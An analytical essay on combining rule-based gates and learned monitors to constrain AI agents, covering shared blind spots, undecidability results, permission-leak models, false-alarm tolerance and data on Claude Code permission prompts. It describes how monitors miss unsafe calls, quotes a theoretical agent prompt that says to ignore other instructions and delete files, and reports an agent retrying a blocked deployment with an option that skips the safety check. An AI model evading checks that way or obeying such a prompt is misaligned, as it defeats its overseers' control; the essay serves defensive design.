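| 800 plain calls | 5% (40) | 2.5% (20) | 1 |
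| 200 hard calls | 80% (160) | 40% (80) | 64 |
| Total | 200 | 100 | 65 |

The gate still misses 20% overall and the monitor 10%, and their errors are independent within each group. Yet together they miss 6.5%, more than three times the 2% expected from multiplying their overall miss rates. At worst, the gate would miss everything the monitor misses, and adding the gate to the monitor would not reduce the misses.

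Two models are especially likely to share blind spots. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar errors, as do models from the same developer. Adding a different kind of model may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that LLM judges and specialised decision models make correlated errors, and that using one after the other brings only small gains.

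Legal questions and grading aren't tool calls, and a majority vote is different from letting any one model block a call. In the Colombian test, at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A monitor that blocks a call if any of the 15 models objects might therefore catch nearly every unsafe call, but it would also block a safe call whenever even one model wrongly objected.

A rule and a model should share fewer blind spots than two models do because they work so differently, but they can still share some. For example, if the employee disputes the Hartley bill by telephone, the gate has no list entry to check and the monitor has no message to read, so both allow the payment.

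### Which layer provides the assurance?

Critics of layering object that nobody can tell which layer provides the safety. For example, Google generates malicious websites and measures how often they succeed against Chrome's combined defences. It couldn't tell from a low success rate whether the site limits or the reviewing model had stopped the attacks. One layer could stop working without anyone noticing because another made up for it.

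Littlewood and Rushby offer a partial answer, based on the British nuclear power station Sizewell B, which has two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody thought it plausible that the software was perfect. The secondary system is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults.

In the invoice company, the monitor is the complex system and the gate is the simple one. Let p_A be the chance that the monitor misses an unsafe call and p_B the chance that the gate has *any* fault. A gate with no faults stops every call it is supposed to stop. In the worst case, a faulty gate fails whenever the monitor does. The chance that both miss an unsafe call is therefore at most p_A × p_B. Hard calls no longer make the multiplication invalid, because whether the gate has a fault doesn't depend on the call. If the monitor misses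 10% of unsafe calls and the gate has a 2% chance of being faulty, the limit is 0.2%.

This works only if "fault" covers every way of failing to prevent the harm. A gate that correctly enforces a limit on single payments, but lets a larger invoice be paid in four parts, counts as faulty. Littlewood and Rushby also add a term C for causes that defeat both systems, which makes the upper limit roughly C + p_A × p_B. For example, an agent that can pay through the bank's website avoids both checks. If C is 1%, the total is 1.2%, most of which comes from C. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that 0.001% could be a reasonable value of C for a critical system with a thorough safety case, which few office assistants will have.

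The calculation also applies only to harms that the gate is designed to stop. The gate does not help with the disputed bill, so the company has only the monitor's measured miss rate for that harm. The objection is therefore a good reason not to quote one figure for the whole system. The company can instead list the harms, name the check it relies on for each, and test that check with the others switched off. Parker already distinguishes Chrome's layers in this way, describing the site limits as auditable and the detector of planted instructions as useful but unable to catch everything.

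## Which harms can be written as rules about tools and data

Before the invoice company can choose a check for each harm, it has to know which harms a rule about tools and data can describe. "Never pay more than 1,000 dollars without approval" is about a tool and a number, but applying "never pay a bill the employee disputes" requires knowing what somebody said and meant. The mathematical impossibility proofs that some critics cite against static analysis are correct, but they don't show that no analysis can work for the simple rules.

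### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem (1953) concerns questions about what a program does, rather than how its code is written. Unless such a question has the same answer for all programs, it is undecidable, meaning that no analyser can answer it correctly for every program.

No analyser can correctly report, for every program, whether it could ever make a payment. If one could, we could take any program P that makes no payments and write a new program that runs P and then pays an invoice. The new program pays only if P finishes, so the analyser's report would tell us whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can work this out for every P.

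Møller and Schwartzbach prove that no analyser can always decide whether a program may fail, even when every program it checks is guaranteed to finish. Their proof uses a step limit, and the same method applies to payments. Given any program P, we can write a new program that takes a number n, runs P for at most n steps, and pays only if P has finished by then. The new program always stops, but whether any n leads to a payment depends on whether P ever finishes, which no analyser can decide for every P.

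Even a few lines of code without a loop can be hard to analyse. Møller and Schwartzbach give the example of code that tests whether the cubes of three whole numbers add up to 42. From 1954 until 2019, nobody knew whether such numbers existed, and finding them took over a million hours of computing. Before they were found, nobody could tell whether code that makes a payment only when x³ + y³ + z³ = 42 would ever make one.

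An analyser for ordinary programs therefore has to miss some violations, raise some false alarms, or sometimes give no answer. The theorem doesn't determine how often this happens. An analyser could be right about every program one company writes and still fail on programs written only to prove a theorem.

The theorem also doesn't apply to the search of the invoice assistant's tool graph. The graph has eight steps, so the search always finishes, and its answer about the graph is exact. The search raised false alarms because the graph left out facts such as the bank's limit on transfers.

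### When permissions can spread

Permissions have their own impossibility result. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) describes a computer's permissions as a table called an access matrix. It has a row for each user or program and a column for each thing they might use, and each cell lists rights such as "read". Commands check that certain rights are present, then add or remove rights, rows or columns. For example, one command lets a file's owner give a colleague the right to read it.

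A right leaks when a command puts it in a cell that didn't have it before. Ordinary sharing also counts as a leak, so Harrison and colleagues suggest removing trusted users from the table before asking whether a right could leak. They proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every such system. They did this by making the table imitate a computer. A chain of rows serves as the memory, the rights in the cells serve as symbols, and each command carries out one step of a calculation. A particular right leaks exactly when the calculation finishes, so an algorithm that could always predict leaks would also solve Turing's halting problem.

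If nothing can change the invoice assistant's permissions, the company can check them by reading the table. That isn't enough when agents can create other agents and pass permissions to them. Suppose the company splits the assistant into an email agent and a payment agent, and both can create helpers and share permissions. No single method can determine, for every set of sharing rules, whether the email agent could ever get permission to make payments.

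Harrison and colleagues wrote that their result "should not dampen the spirits" of people verifying operating systems, who would have to work on restricted or individual cases. They solved one restricted case, in which each command makes only one change, but considered it unrealistic. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found an error in the original proof of how hard that case is. The question also becomes decidable if commands can't create new rows or columns, though answering it may take impractically long.

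A more useful restriction appeared in the same year. As the textbook chapter *Foundational Results* recounts, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system in which the time needed to answer the question grows only in proportion to the system's size. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, describes a version with just four rules:

- *Take*: if x has the "take" right over y, x can copy any right that y has.
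- *Grant*: if x has the "grant" right over y, x can give y any right that x has.
- *Create*: x can create something new and have any rights over it.
- *Remove*: x can give up its own rights.

Suppose the email agent has the "grant" right over the payment agent, but not the "take" right. It seems that rights can only flow from the email agent to the payment agent. But the email agent can get the right to pay in four steps:

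1. It creates a shared folder that it can take from and grant to.
2. It gives the payment agent the right to grant things to the folder.
3. The payment agent grants the folder its right to pay.
4. The email agent takes that right from the folder.

If every node in the graph can act, an agent can get a right exactly when some node already has it and a chain of "take" or "grant" arrows connects that node to the agent, whichever way the arrows point. A single search of the graph finds any such chain.

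The test assumes that everyone cooperates, as the payment agent does in step 3. This is sensible when a planted instruction could cause an agent to share its rights. Snyder also gives a test for theft, in which the right's original owners never grant it to anyone.

Take-grant allows a guarantee because it restricts what the system can do. Cedar's designers similarly left general loops out of their policy language. A company that wants provable limits on its agents should therefore choose simple sharing rules at the start, since a better analyser can't make up for rules that are too general.

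### Can anyone verify an arbitrary agent?

*SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agent security, applies the same reasoning to AI agents. It proves that no verifier can decide for every agent whether it will respect a fixed set of permissions. The proof uses an agent whose prompt tells it to ignore all other instructions, simulate some program, and delete the computer's files if that program finishes. A verifier that could always classify such agents could also decide whether any program finishes, which Turing proved impossible. The paper concludes that static access control is "structurally incapable of governing probabilistic agent behaviors".

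The theorem holds for an idealised agent that can simulate any program without errors or memory limits. But it concerns only what the agent will try to do, which the company doesn't need to predict. If the agent has no tool that can delete files, or a gate blocks every deletion, the files survive whether or not the program finishes. To verify this, the company has to examine the tools and the gate, which can be much simpler than the agent. The analysis can assume the model could request any call at any time, and determine what the rest of the system would allow.

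This is an over-approximation, so it causes some false alarms. The company may refuse to deploy an agent because it has a dangerous tool, even though its model would never have used that tool.

Shi and colleagues also argue against checks that judge each action in its current context. Listing the files in a folder looks harmless, but it may be the first step towards deleting them, and nobody can predict the rest of the run. A gate can allow the listing and refuse the deletion if the agent attempts it, so it doesn't need to predict what the agent will do next.

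The objection is stronger when an agent can do harm with a permission it needs for its job. An agent with permission to read email can summarise meeting notes or collect password-reset links. A rule that only grants or denies access to email can't allow one and block the other.

Shi and colleagues would base permissions on changing estimates of trust and risk instead of fixing them. An action would go ahead if its trust score divided by its risk score is above a threshold. This may work well, but their theorem gives no reason to expect it to work better than fixed permissions. The software that computes the scores is also a program, as is a learned monitor, so neither can predict every agent's behaviour exactly.

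### What a gate can enforce

A gate only has to judge a run as it happens, but this also limits which policies it can enforce. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) works out the limits for any monitor that watches one run and stops it before it breaks the policy. Such a policy must have three features:

- One can judge each run without knowing what happens in other runs.
- Once a run has broken the policy, nothing it does later can repair this.
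- Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

Policies with these features are called safety properties. Schneider's example forbids sending a message after reading a file. To enforce this, the monitor only has to remember whether the run has read a file. The invoice company could use the same kind of rule to block outside email once the assistant has opened a confidential file.

The monitor also needs a complete list of the ways to send a message. Schneider warns that some may be hidden deep inside the system. An agent with a shell has a great many ways to send one.

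"Every supplier eventually gets a reply" isn't a safety property, because the assistant could still reply later, however long it has waited. A monitor can enforce "within ten steps" by stopping the run before the eleventh, but it can't enforce "within ten minutes" in the same way, because time keeps passing after the assistant is stopped. The slides *Science of Security Historical Perspective* also list rules about averages among the policies a monitor can't enforce.

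Some policies about information are also out of reach, because a single run doesn't show whether the assistant broke them. Suppose the assistant knows the company's bank balance, which is secret, and emails a supplier that payment will come on Friday. If the assistant always names Friday, the email reveals nothing about the balance. But if it names Monday when the company has plenty of money and Friday when it doesn't, a supplier who knows the habit learns that money is short. The run with the Friday email can be identical in both cases, so a monitor that sees only this run can't tell whether the secret leaked.

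Schneider notes that monitors meant to prevent data leaks enforce a stricter policy than that. For example, a monitor might forbid all outside email once the assistant has read an account balance.

Schneider's limits don't apply to static analysis, which can consider all possible runs together. In an ordinary program, static analysis might show that the code that sets the payment day never uses the balance. But if a language model that has read the balance chooses the day, a sound analysis has to assume, as FIDES does at run time, that the balance may have affected the choice.

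### Twelve harms at the invoice company

The table sorts twelve things the invoice assistant might do wrong by what a check would have to know to stop them.

| Harm | What the check has to know |
|---|---|
| **Tools, arguments and data origin** | |
| Raises its own payment limit | Which tool can change the settings |
| Emails the payroll file to an outsider | The file and the recipient |
| Pays into an account number taken from an email | Where the number came from |
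| **Recorded state** | |
| Pays more than 1,000 dollars without approval | The amount and the approval log |
| Pays a 3,000-dollar invoice in four parts | The total already paid on that invoice |
| Pays the same invoice twice | The invoices already paid |
| Emails an outsider after opening a confidential file | What the run has opened |
| Changes a supplier's record without reading it first | What the run has read |
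| **Intent or content** | |
| Pays the bill the employee complained about on Tuesday | Whether the complaint still stands |
| Pays the wrong one of two suppliers with similar names | Which one the employee meant |
| Promises a supplier a higher price | What the email commits the company to |
| Mentions a colleague's illness in a reply | What the text reveals, and to whom |

Eight of the twelve need no judgment about meaning, although a careful employee might call several of them common sense. The rule about account numbers needs a system such as CaMeL to track where data came from. Most of the rules about recorded state need only a short log or a running total that the gate can read.

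Static analysis can settle some of these cases before deployment. For example, if it shows that no tool can write to the settings, the assistant can't raise its own limit. For a rule about an amount or an account number, the analysis can usually show only that every route to payment passes through the gate, which checks the actual value at runtime. Static analysis can also check rules about history if a few states can record the relevant facts, such as whether the run has opened a confidential file. A rule that depends on a list of all invoices paid so far would need too many states.

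### Four gates for an airline

*Reason Less, Verify More* tested rules about recorded state on 50 airline customer-service tasks from the τ²-bench benchmark. The agent receives the airline's policy as a written document, but the tools don't enforce it. If the agent cancels a non-refundable booking, the tool carries out the cancellation and reports no error. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, 78% of failures left the database wrong without any tool reporting an error.

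The researchers added four gates, which checked:

- whether a booking qualifies for cancellation, given its fare, timing, insurance and any flights already taken
- whether a baggage change follows the allowance and charges the right price
- whether the agent is trying to change the number of passengers, which the policy forbids
- whether the agent has read a record before changing it

When a gate refuses a call, it gives the agent a reason, and the agent can try something else. But if a gate crashes, the call goes through. This design is meant to avoid accidental blocks, but a company protecting payments would probably want a crash to block the call.

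The agent completed 42.0% of 250 trials with the gates, up from 29.6% without them. In a second experiment with 750 trials in each condition, the completion rate rose from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, with the share of tasks it completed in all five attempts rising from 8% to 26%.

Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks where a gate blocked an action. Success on these rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the gates handled this correctly in all 16 attempts because the gate checks the booking, not the customer's claims. Agents without the gates succeeded at most once in 16.

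The individual gates varied a lot in quality. The researchers counted a refusal as correct if the benchmark's reference solution also avoided the call. They included a fifth gate, for basic-economy tickets, which was not part of the main set:

| Gate | Calls refused | Correct refusals | Change in success when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 (100%) | −2 points |
| Read before changing | 90 | 70 (78%) | +3 points |
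| Baggage | 42 | 2 (5%) | +3 points |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 (83%) | +6 points |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 (100%) | +4 points |

Even a policy that is easy to state as a rule may be easy to code wrongly. Code can calculate baggage allowances, but the baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42.

The paper attributes nearly all of the improvement to the cancellation gate. This is the only gate whose removal made the agent do worse, but removing it lowered the agent's score by only 2 points, which is hard to reconcile with a total gain of about 12. The evidence that the gates helped as a set is much stronger than the evidence about which gate was responsible.

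A stronger model, GPT-5.2, also tried to break the policy, and gates refused at least one call in 43 of its 250 trials. Its success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the test was not repeated, and the true gain could be close to zero. Three tasks where the gates intervened went worse than before. With GPT-4o mini, another task failed all five times because the agent kept getting the same refusal.

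Gates did not help in two other tests. The benchmark's retail tools already block most forbidden actions, so the gates mainly duplicated existing checks. Success on eight retail tasks fell from 62.5% to 57.8%. The drop could be chance, though a bug in a gate also blocked some corrected attempts. On a second benchmark, BFCL, the gate blocked nothing in 200 tasks because the agent made kinds of mistakes that the gate did not check for.

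The researchers conclude from these results that a gate needs three things to be useful. The agent's calls must have arguments that code can read, the tools must be able to carry out forbidden actions, and code must be able to decide the rule from the call and the current data. To measure the benefit, a benchmark must also check the final state of the database and include tasks that tempt the agent to break the rules. The researchers looked for a second benchmark that met all five conditions and didn't find one.

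The positive result comes from a single airline benchmark, and the researchers tested the gates on the same tasks they had when they wrote the gates. They also didn't test whether stating the same rules more forcefully in the prompt would work just as well. Some of the gain may come from the reasons given with each refusal, which give the agent a hint about what to do next.

### Turning vague requests into rules

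"Clean up the PR" is harder to turn into a rule than an airline's cancellation policy. Anthropic's classifier took these words as consent to a force-push, which Anthropic counted as a mistake. The user may have wanted only a tidier description of the proposed changes. But some users would want the agent to combine a dozen small changes into one, which usually requires a force-push if those changes are already on the shared server.

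A gate can use the project's own records to decide which force-pushes to allow. Version control stores who made each change, so code can work out which changes a force-push would erase and block the push if any of them belong to someone else. This rule protects colleagues' work and still allows most ordinary tidying, without interpreting what the user meant by "clean up". But it can't determine whether the user wanted to erase their own earlier changes. A person or a model has to interpret the request or ask the user.

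Supporters of rules can also argue that many policies that seem vague become exact once the check has the right data. Several of Anthropic's incidents fit this argument. In one, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the most similar name. A gate that can look up each job's owner could at least protect everyone else's jobs. In another, a safety check stopped the agent from deploying software, so the agent tried again with an option that skips the check. A rule could forbid that option.

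Even a rule like "don't send our data outside" can be made fairly exact. Anthropic lets organisations list the code repositories, storage and web domains they trust, and its classifier treats data sent anywhere else as a possible leak. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that the classifier also checks whether a push is going to a public, private or trusted destination. The classifier now receives the current state of the repository before a command that could discard unsaved work.

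But Anthropic gives most of this data to a model rather than a fixed rule. Its changes are good evidence that the right data makes a decision easier, but weaker evidence that the decision no longer needs judgment.

The invoice company could use the same approach for most of the harms in the last part of the table. It could add a "disputed" box to each invoice, require a purchase-order number that identifies the supplier, and let the assistant send suppliers only standard messages with a few blanks to fill in. But someone would have to tick the box and issue the purchase orders, and the assistant couldn't answer unusual questions from suppliers. Replies to colleagues would still need a check on their content, because no database field marks every sentence that reveals an illness.

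The company could also have a model read employees' messages and tick the "disputed" box when it finds a complaint. Code would then enforce the rule for disputes, but it would miss any complaint that the model misread.

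## What false alarms cost and when people accept them

A company can write good rules for most of its harms and still get little protection, because people can usually switch off a check that interrupts them too often. Software companies have had this problem for decades with static analysers for ordinary code, which many developers stopped using even though the analysers found real bugs.

### Three attempts at Google

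FindBugs searches compiled Java code for patterns that tend to cause bugs. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) describes three failed attempts to make FindBugs part of Google engineers' work.

In 2006, a small team began running FindBugs over all of Google's code every night and listing the results on a dashboard. FindBugs found hundreds of bugs, but few engineers looked at the dashboard, because it was outside their usual work and mixed new problems with old ones.

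The team then sorted the new warnings by hand and filed bug reports for the most important ones. In May 2009, hundreds of engineers spent a week on the backlog. They reviewed 3,954 warnings and filed bug reports for 44% of them, but fixed only 16%. Many of the warnings were correct but not important enough to fix.

Finally, the team had FindBugs post its warnings as comments in code review, where a colleague reads each change before it joins the shared code. Engineers could hide warnings and filter them by confidence, so two people working on the same code might see different warnings. Unhelpful warnings also made engineers lose trust in the tool, and Google dropped the feature in 2011. *Tricorder* (2015), by Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, reports that by 2014 only 35 developers were running FindBugs from the command line, and 20 of them ran it just once.

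### Effective false positives

Google's team decided that a warning's effect mattered more than its technical correctness. They call a warning an "effective false positive" if the developer who sees it takes no useful action. This includes correct warnings that nobody understands, but not mistaken ones that lead someone to write clearer code.

For example, one check flagged calls that passed too many values to a text-formatting function. The function accepts only the placeholder %s, but developers were using others. The warning was always right, but about once a week somebody reported it as a mistake. The reports stopped when the team reworded the message to say that only %s works.

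Tricorder, the system that now runs analysers during Google's code reviews, collects this kind of feedback automatically. A reviewer can click "Please fix" on a warning, the author can apply a suggested fix, and either can click "Not useful". As Sadowski and colleagues described it in 2015, each analyser has a score:

not-useful rate = "Not useful" clicks / ("Not useful" + "Please fix" + "Apply fix" clicks)

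When an analyser's rate reaches 10%, it goes on probation and its author has to improve it. Above 25%, Google may switch it off immediately. The rate across all analysers was typically about 5%.

This score probably understates the problem, because it doesn't count warnings that developers ignore without clicking anything, though those are effective false positives by Google's own definition. On an average day, Tricorder produced 93,000 findings, which received 716 "Please fix" clicks and 48 "Not useful" clicks. Most of the other findings were on lines the author hadn't changed, where Tricorder normally hides them, but Google couldn't measure how many of the remainder people saw and ignored. In the 2018 article, Sadowski and colleagues say that the originator of the 10% limit chose it "somewhat arbitrarily", though it seemed to suit developers and matched what other companies used.

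Google is much stricter about compiler errors, which stop a developer from building the program. These checks must produce no effective false positives. The team fixes every existing violation in Google's code before turning on a check, so that nobody has to deal with an old problem in the middle of new work. Some teams ask for Tricorder checks that block a change, mostly to enforce narrow rules of their own that raise no false alarms.

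A policy gate is more like a compiler error than a review comment, because the agent can't continue until it satisfies the rule. The rule against paying more than 1,000 dollars without approval would meet Google's standard if the company wants approval for every such payment. A rule that blocks every email containing the word "confidential" would fail it, because it would also block a harmless note saying a meeting is no longer confidential.

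### Timing and trust

Facebook got very different results from the same analyser by changing when developers received its warnings. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019) describes Infer, which looks for crashes and other errors in the company's apps. Facebook first ran it overnight on the whole Android app. The Infer team chose 20 to 30 issues and assigned each to the developer who seemed best able to fix it. Developers fixed almost none of these issues, although the team believed that fewer than 20% of Infer's warnings were false.

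Facebook then had Infer comment on each code change during review, and developers fixed over 70% of the issues, although the analysis and its false-positive rate had not changed. The developers explained that a warning about old code forced them to put aside their current work and recall or learn how that code worked. During review, they were already thinking about the code.

The overnight result is based on very few issues, and warnings about old code may also matter less, since an error that hasn't occurred in a year of use may never occur. Google's developers considered 74% of the issues shown to them as compiler errors to be real problems, compared with 21% of those found in code that had already passed review. Even so, Facebook's experience shows that a low false-positive rate isn't enough to get people to act on warnings.

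This gives the invoice company a reason to ask about the Hartley bill while the employee is reading Hartley's email. The employee would need much longer to answer the same question in a weekly report.

False alarms can also make people distrust real ones. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey, Block and colleagues, 2010) describes selling an analyser called Coverity to about 700 customers. When more than 30% of its reports were false, people ignored the tool. They then began to dismiss complicated real bugs as false alarms, which lowered their trust further. The first few reports mattered most, and a customer might give up if the first three were wrong.

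Because users were impatient with alarms, Coverity aimed to keep false alarms below 20%, and usually accepted more missed bugs to do so. The analyser was deliberately unsound and could skip code that caused too many false alarms. For years the company also left out checks for concurrency errors, which it could find but couldn't explain to many of its users.

Customers also wanted the same results from one run to the next, even after they had changed their code or upgraded the tool. Coverity tried to keep changes in its results below 5% per release and banned randomness from the analysis. A learned monitor may frustrate such users because it can give different verdicts on the same actions. When a fixed rule is wrong, it makes the same mistake each time, so someone can find and correct it.

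Johnson, Song and colleagues interviewed 20 developers for *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (2013). All 20 considered such tools useful in principle, but 14 complained about the output, including its volume, and 19 had trouble understanding the results. Many wanted the tool to suggest a fix. Sixteen worked at a large company and four were graduate students, so the interviews are better evidence of what annoys developers than of how many stop using the tools.

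None of these companies ran an experiment to find how many false alarms make people abandon a tool, so limits such as 10% or 30% are rules of thumb. Some people accept many more. O'Callahan (2017), in *Rising Tolerance For Static Analysis False Positives?*, noticed developers working through large numbers of false alarms in case a few were real, but didn't know why developers had become more tolerant.

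Facebook accepts more false alarms about security than about other problems, probably partly because some missed problems do much more harm than others. Its security analyser, Zoncolan, follows untrusted data through the code and sorts its alarms by how reliable they are. It comments on a developer's change only when an alarm is very likely to be right. It sends less certain alarms to a security engineer on duty and puts the rest on a list that security experts search. In six months, Zoncolan prevented 211 severe problems during code review and found another 122 through the list. If Facebook had deleted every check that raised many false alarms, it would probably have missed some of those 122.

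### Why Airbus uses a sound analyser

Google and Coverity both chose to miss some bugs rather than annoy people with false alarms. Airbus can't accept missed bugs in the software that flies its aircraft, so it uses Astrée, a sound analyser that checks C programs for errors such as dividing by zero or writing outside the bounds of an array.

Even a low rate of false alarms would create a lot of work on a large program. École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* gives the example of a program with 100,000 operations that might fail, where a 1% rate would mean 1,000 false alarms. In November 2003, however, Astrée proved that no such operation could fail in the 132,000-line flight-control program of the Airbus A340, and it raised no false alarms. The analysis took 80 minutes.

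Mauborgne's *ASTRÉE* lists among Airbus's requirements that the company "cannot investigate too many false alarms". Airbus actually needed to get rid of all of them, since a proof isn't finished while any alarm remains unexplained. Delmas and Souyris, in *Astrée* (2007), give another reason to investigate every alarm. After reporting a possible error, Astrée assumes that the error would have stopped the program, so one alarm can hide others. For example, a program that writes past the end of a table could accidentally change another number to zero and later divide by it. Astrée would report the bad write but not the division.

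Delmas and Souyris, who work at Airbus, show how they removed the alarms from another control program of about 200,000 lines:

1. The first run raised 467 alarms. Many came from one small piece of code that the program used repeatedly. Astrée speeds up its work by sometimes assuming a wider range of values than necessary, and here the ranges grew by a factor of 200 or more. The engineers couldn't fix this, so Astrée's developers added a setting that made it widen ranges less often. This left 327 alarms.
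2. Another function divided by the gap between two neighbouring entries in a table. Astrée had considered all positions in the table together and concluded that the gap might be zero. The engineers had it consider each position separately, which left 11 alarms.
3. At least one of the 11 was a real error. The program checked that two inputs weren't too small, then read them again and divided by their sum. The inputs could change between the check and the division.

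In the end, no alarms remained. The real error is like the invoice assistant's code checking one amount before the model pays another.

In *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software*, Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues (2003) got few or no false alarms by adapting a general analyser to one family of programs and letting users adjust it further. This method works because the programs are so similar. They run one main loop that repeatedly reads inputs and computes outputs, and much of their code comes from an automatic generator. Astrée doesn't handle programs that request new memory as they run or contain functions that call themselves. Delmas and Souyris warn that a change to a program can bring the alarms back, so a customer needs continuing support from the analyser's developers.

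An invoice assistant with eight steps and fixed branches is simple enough for a similar approach. A developer can add the bank's transfer limit to the graph once and permanently remove the false alarm about large payments. A coding agent that can run any shell command has no such structure, so each alarm the developer removes may be followed by many new ones.

### Restrictions people stop noticing

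Programmers also accept false alarms from type checkers, which reject a program if it might, for instance, add a number to text. Most type checkers reject the program even if the faulty line is in a branch that can never run. Programmers seldom mind, because the error appears as they write the line and usually takes seconds to fix. They also learn to write code that the checker accepts.

People are less tolerant when a similar check requires extra work on code that already runs. Some of Google's developers use a checker that needs notes in the code, such as which lock protects a variable from simultaneous changes. If a note is missing, the checker correctly reports that it can't confirm the code is safe. Sadowski and colleagues found that some developers called these reports false positives because the code had no bug.

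Facebook moved its website's code from PHP to Hack, a version of the language with optional type checks, partly to make the code easier to analyse. When the team building Zoncolan looked through the company's past security bugs, they found that Hack or a secure framework now prevented most of them. A company that builds agents can similarly give them narrow tools from the start. If the payment tool accepts only a supplier number, not an account number, nobody has to deal with alarms about unknown accounts.

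### What users do with permission prompts

In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs most shell commands. The check is a strict rule, and a person makes the final decision. Users approve 97% of these requests, by Anthropic's count. If clicking "approve" doesn't count as a useful action, all of those requests are effective false positives, and the rate is far above the 10% that Google allows in code review.

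Many users have responded by loosening the rule. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow any command that starts an interpreter such as Python, which is almost as permissive because a Python program can delete files or send them over the network. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with such rules, so either almost half of users or about a quarter have very broad rules.

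Sixty-two percent of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed.

These figures are strong evidence against asking a person about every command. A rule that looks strict in the documentation may give almost no protection once users have adjusted it, so a company should measure the safety of the settings people actually use. A looser rule may even give more protection. If the invoice assistant asked for approval of every payment above 10 dollars, employees would soon approve the requests without reading them, but they might read each one if it asked only about payments above 1,000 dollars.

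Most requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The experiment with paid testers is better evidence of carelessness. Some of the sessions without checks may run on disposable machines, where mistakes do little harm, but Anthropic doesn't report these separately.

The prompts are a problem because they appear for a whole class of commands, almost all of them harmless, and a person has to pick out the few that are not. The figures don't show that fixed rules fail when nobody has to click through a prompt. A gate that allows an 840-dollar payment without a prompt takes none of the employee's time, and Amazon's Zelkova answers millions of queries a day about access policies.

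Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more carefully than single commands. This is plausible, since a plan is easier to compare with what the user wanted. But people can also reject a plan because they dislike the design or want to add something, so the 39% can't be compared directly with the 3% of commands that users refuse for any reason. Still, if the invoice assistant listed the week's payments for the employee before it started, the employee would have a good chance to notice the disputed Hartley bill.

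### When a block is worth its cost

Suppose an action has a chance p of being harmful. Let c be the cost of blocking a safe action and L the loss from allowing a harmful one. Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c, and allowing has an expected cost of p × L. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

p × L > (1 − p) × c, or p > c / (c + L).

If an employee needs two dollars' worth of time to sort out a wrong block, some (invented) losses at the invoice company give these thresholds:

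| Harm | Loss | Block if the chance of harm is above |
|---|---|---|
| Sends a supplier the same email twice | $10 | 16.7% |
| Pays a forged invoice | $840 | 0.24% (about 1 in 420) |
| Sends the payroll file to an outsider | $50,000 | 0.004% (about 1 in 25,000) |

For the payroll file, the company should accept thousands of wrong blocks to prevent one leak. For flight-control software, the loss is so large that the threshold is practically zero, so it makes sense to investigate any error that nobody has ruled out, as a sound analysis requires. If the company used the same threshold for every action, it would either block far too many emails or allow far too many leaks.

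The cost of a wrong block also includes its effect on trust. If each wrong block has a 1% chance of making the employee switch off a check that would otherwise prevent $500 of losses, c rises by $5, and the threshold for the forged invoice rises from 0.24% to 7/847, or 0.83%. False alarms can therefore justify a less sensitive check, as Coverity's developers found.

Take auto mode's error rates from March, 0.4% of safe calls blocked and 17% of overeager actions missed. If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, 100,000 actions would give:

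| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 83 | 17 | 100 |
| Safe | 400 | 99,500 | 99,900 |

Only 83 of the 483 blocks, about 17%, are correct. (That this equals the miss rate is a coincidence.) The other 83% are mistakes.

Even so, these blocks save money overall if an average harmful action costs more than about five times as much as an average wrong block, since there are 400 wrong blocks and 83 correct ones. But this record is far worse than the point at which Google may switch an analyser off. People may abandon a check that saves them money because they notice each interruption but not the accidents it prevents.

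To bring wrong blocks down to 10% of all blocks, the monitor would have to block only about 1 in 11,000 safe actions while still catching as many dangerous ones. A gate that enforces an exact rule can avoid false positives for that rule entirely, however rare violations are. But if the rule also forbids harmless actions, as a ban on all force-pushes does, most of the gate's blocks can still be mistakes.

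Long tasks make wrong blocks more noticeable. If a monitor blocks 0.4% of safe calls and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one wrong block in 200 safe calls is

1 − 0.996²⁰⁰ ≈ 55%.

If mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one wrong block is about 18% in a session of 50 calls and 98% in a session of 1,000. Real mistakes are likely to cluster, for instance when an agent repeats a command that the monitor wrongly blocks. At the same average rate, fewer sessions would then have a wrong block, but those sessions would have several.

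The same arithmetic casts doubt on one of Anthropic's arguments. About 10% of sessions at its customer Gusto had at least one block, and Anthropic presents this as evidence that auto mode does useful work without slowing down legitimate tasks. But at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, false alarms alone would block something in about 10% of sessions if each session had 26 calls, all of them safe. Someone would have to examine the blocks to judge whether they were useful.

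### When the agent handles the alarm

Because auto mode lets the agent look for another way after a refusal, a wrong block may waste only a few seconds of computing time. If that lowers c from two dollars to five cents, the threshold for blocking the forged invoice falls from 1 in 420 to about 1 in 17,000. An agent also already has the task in its context, so a false alarm doesn't interrupt other work as it did for Facebook's developers. Supporters conclude that people will tolerate many more false alarms from checks on agents.

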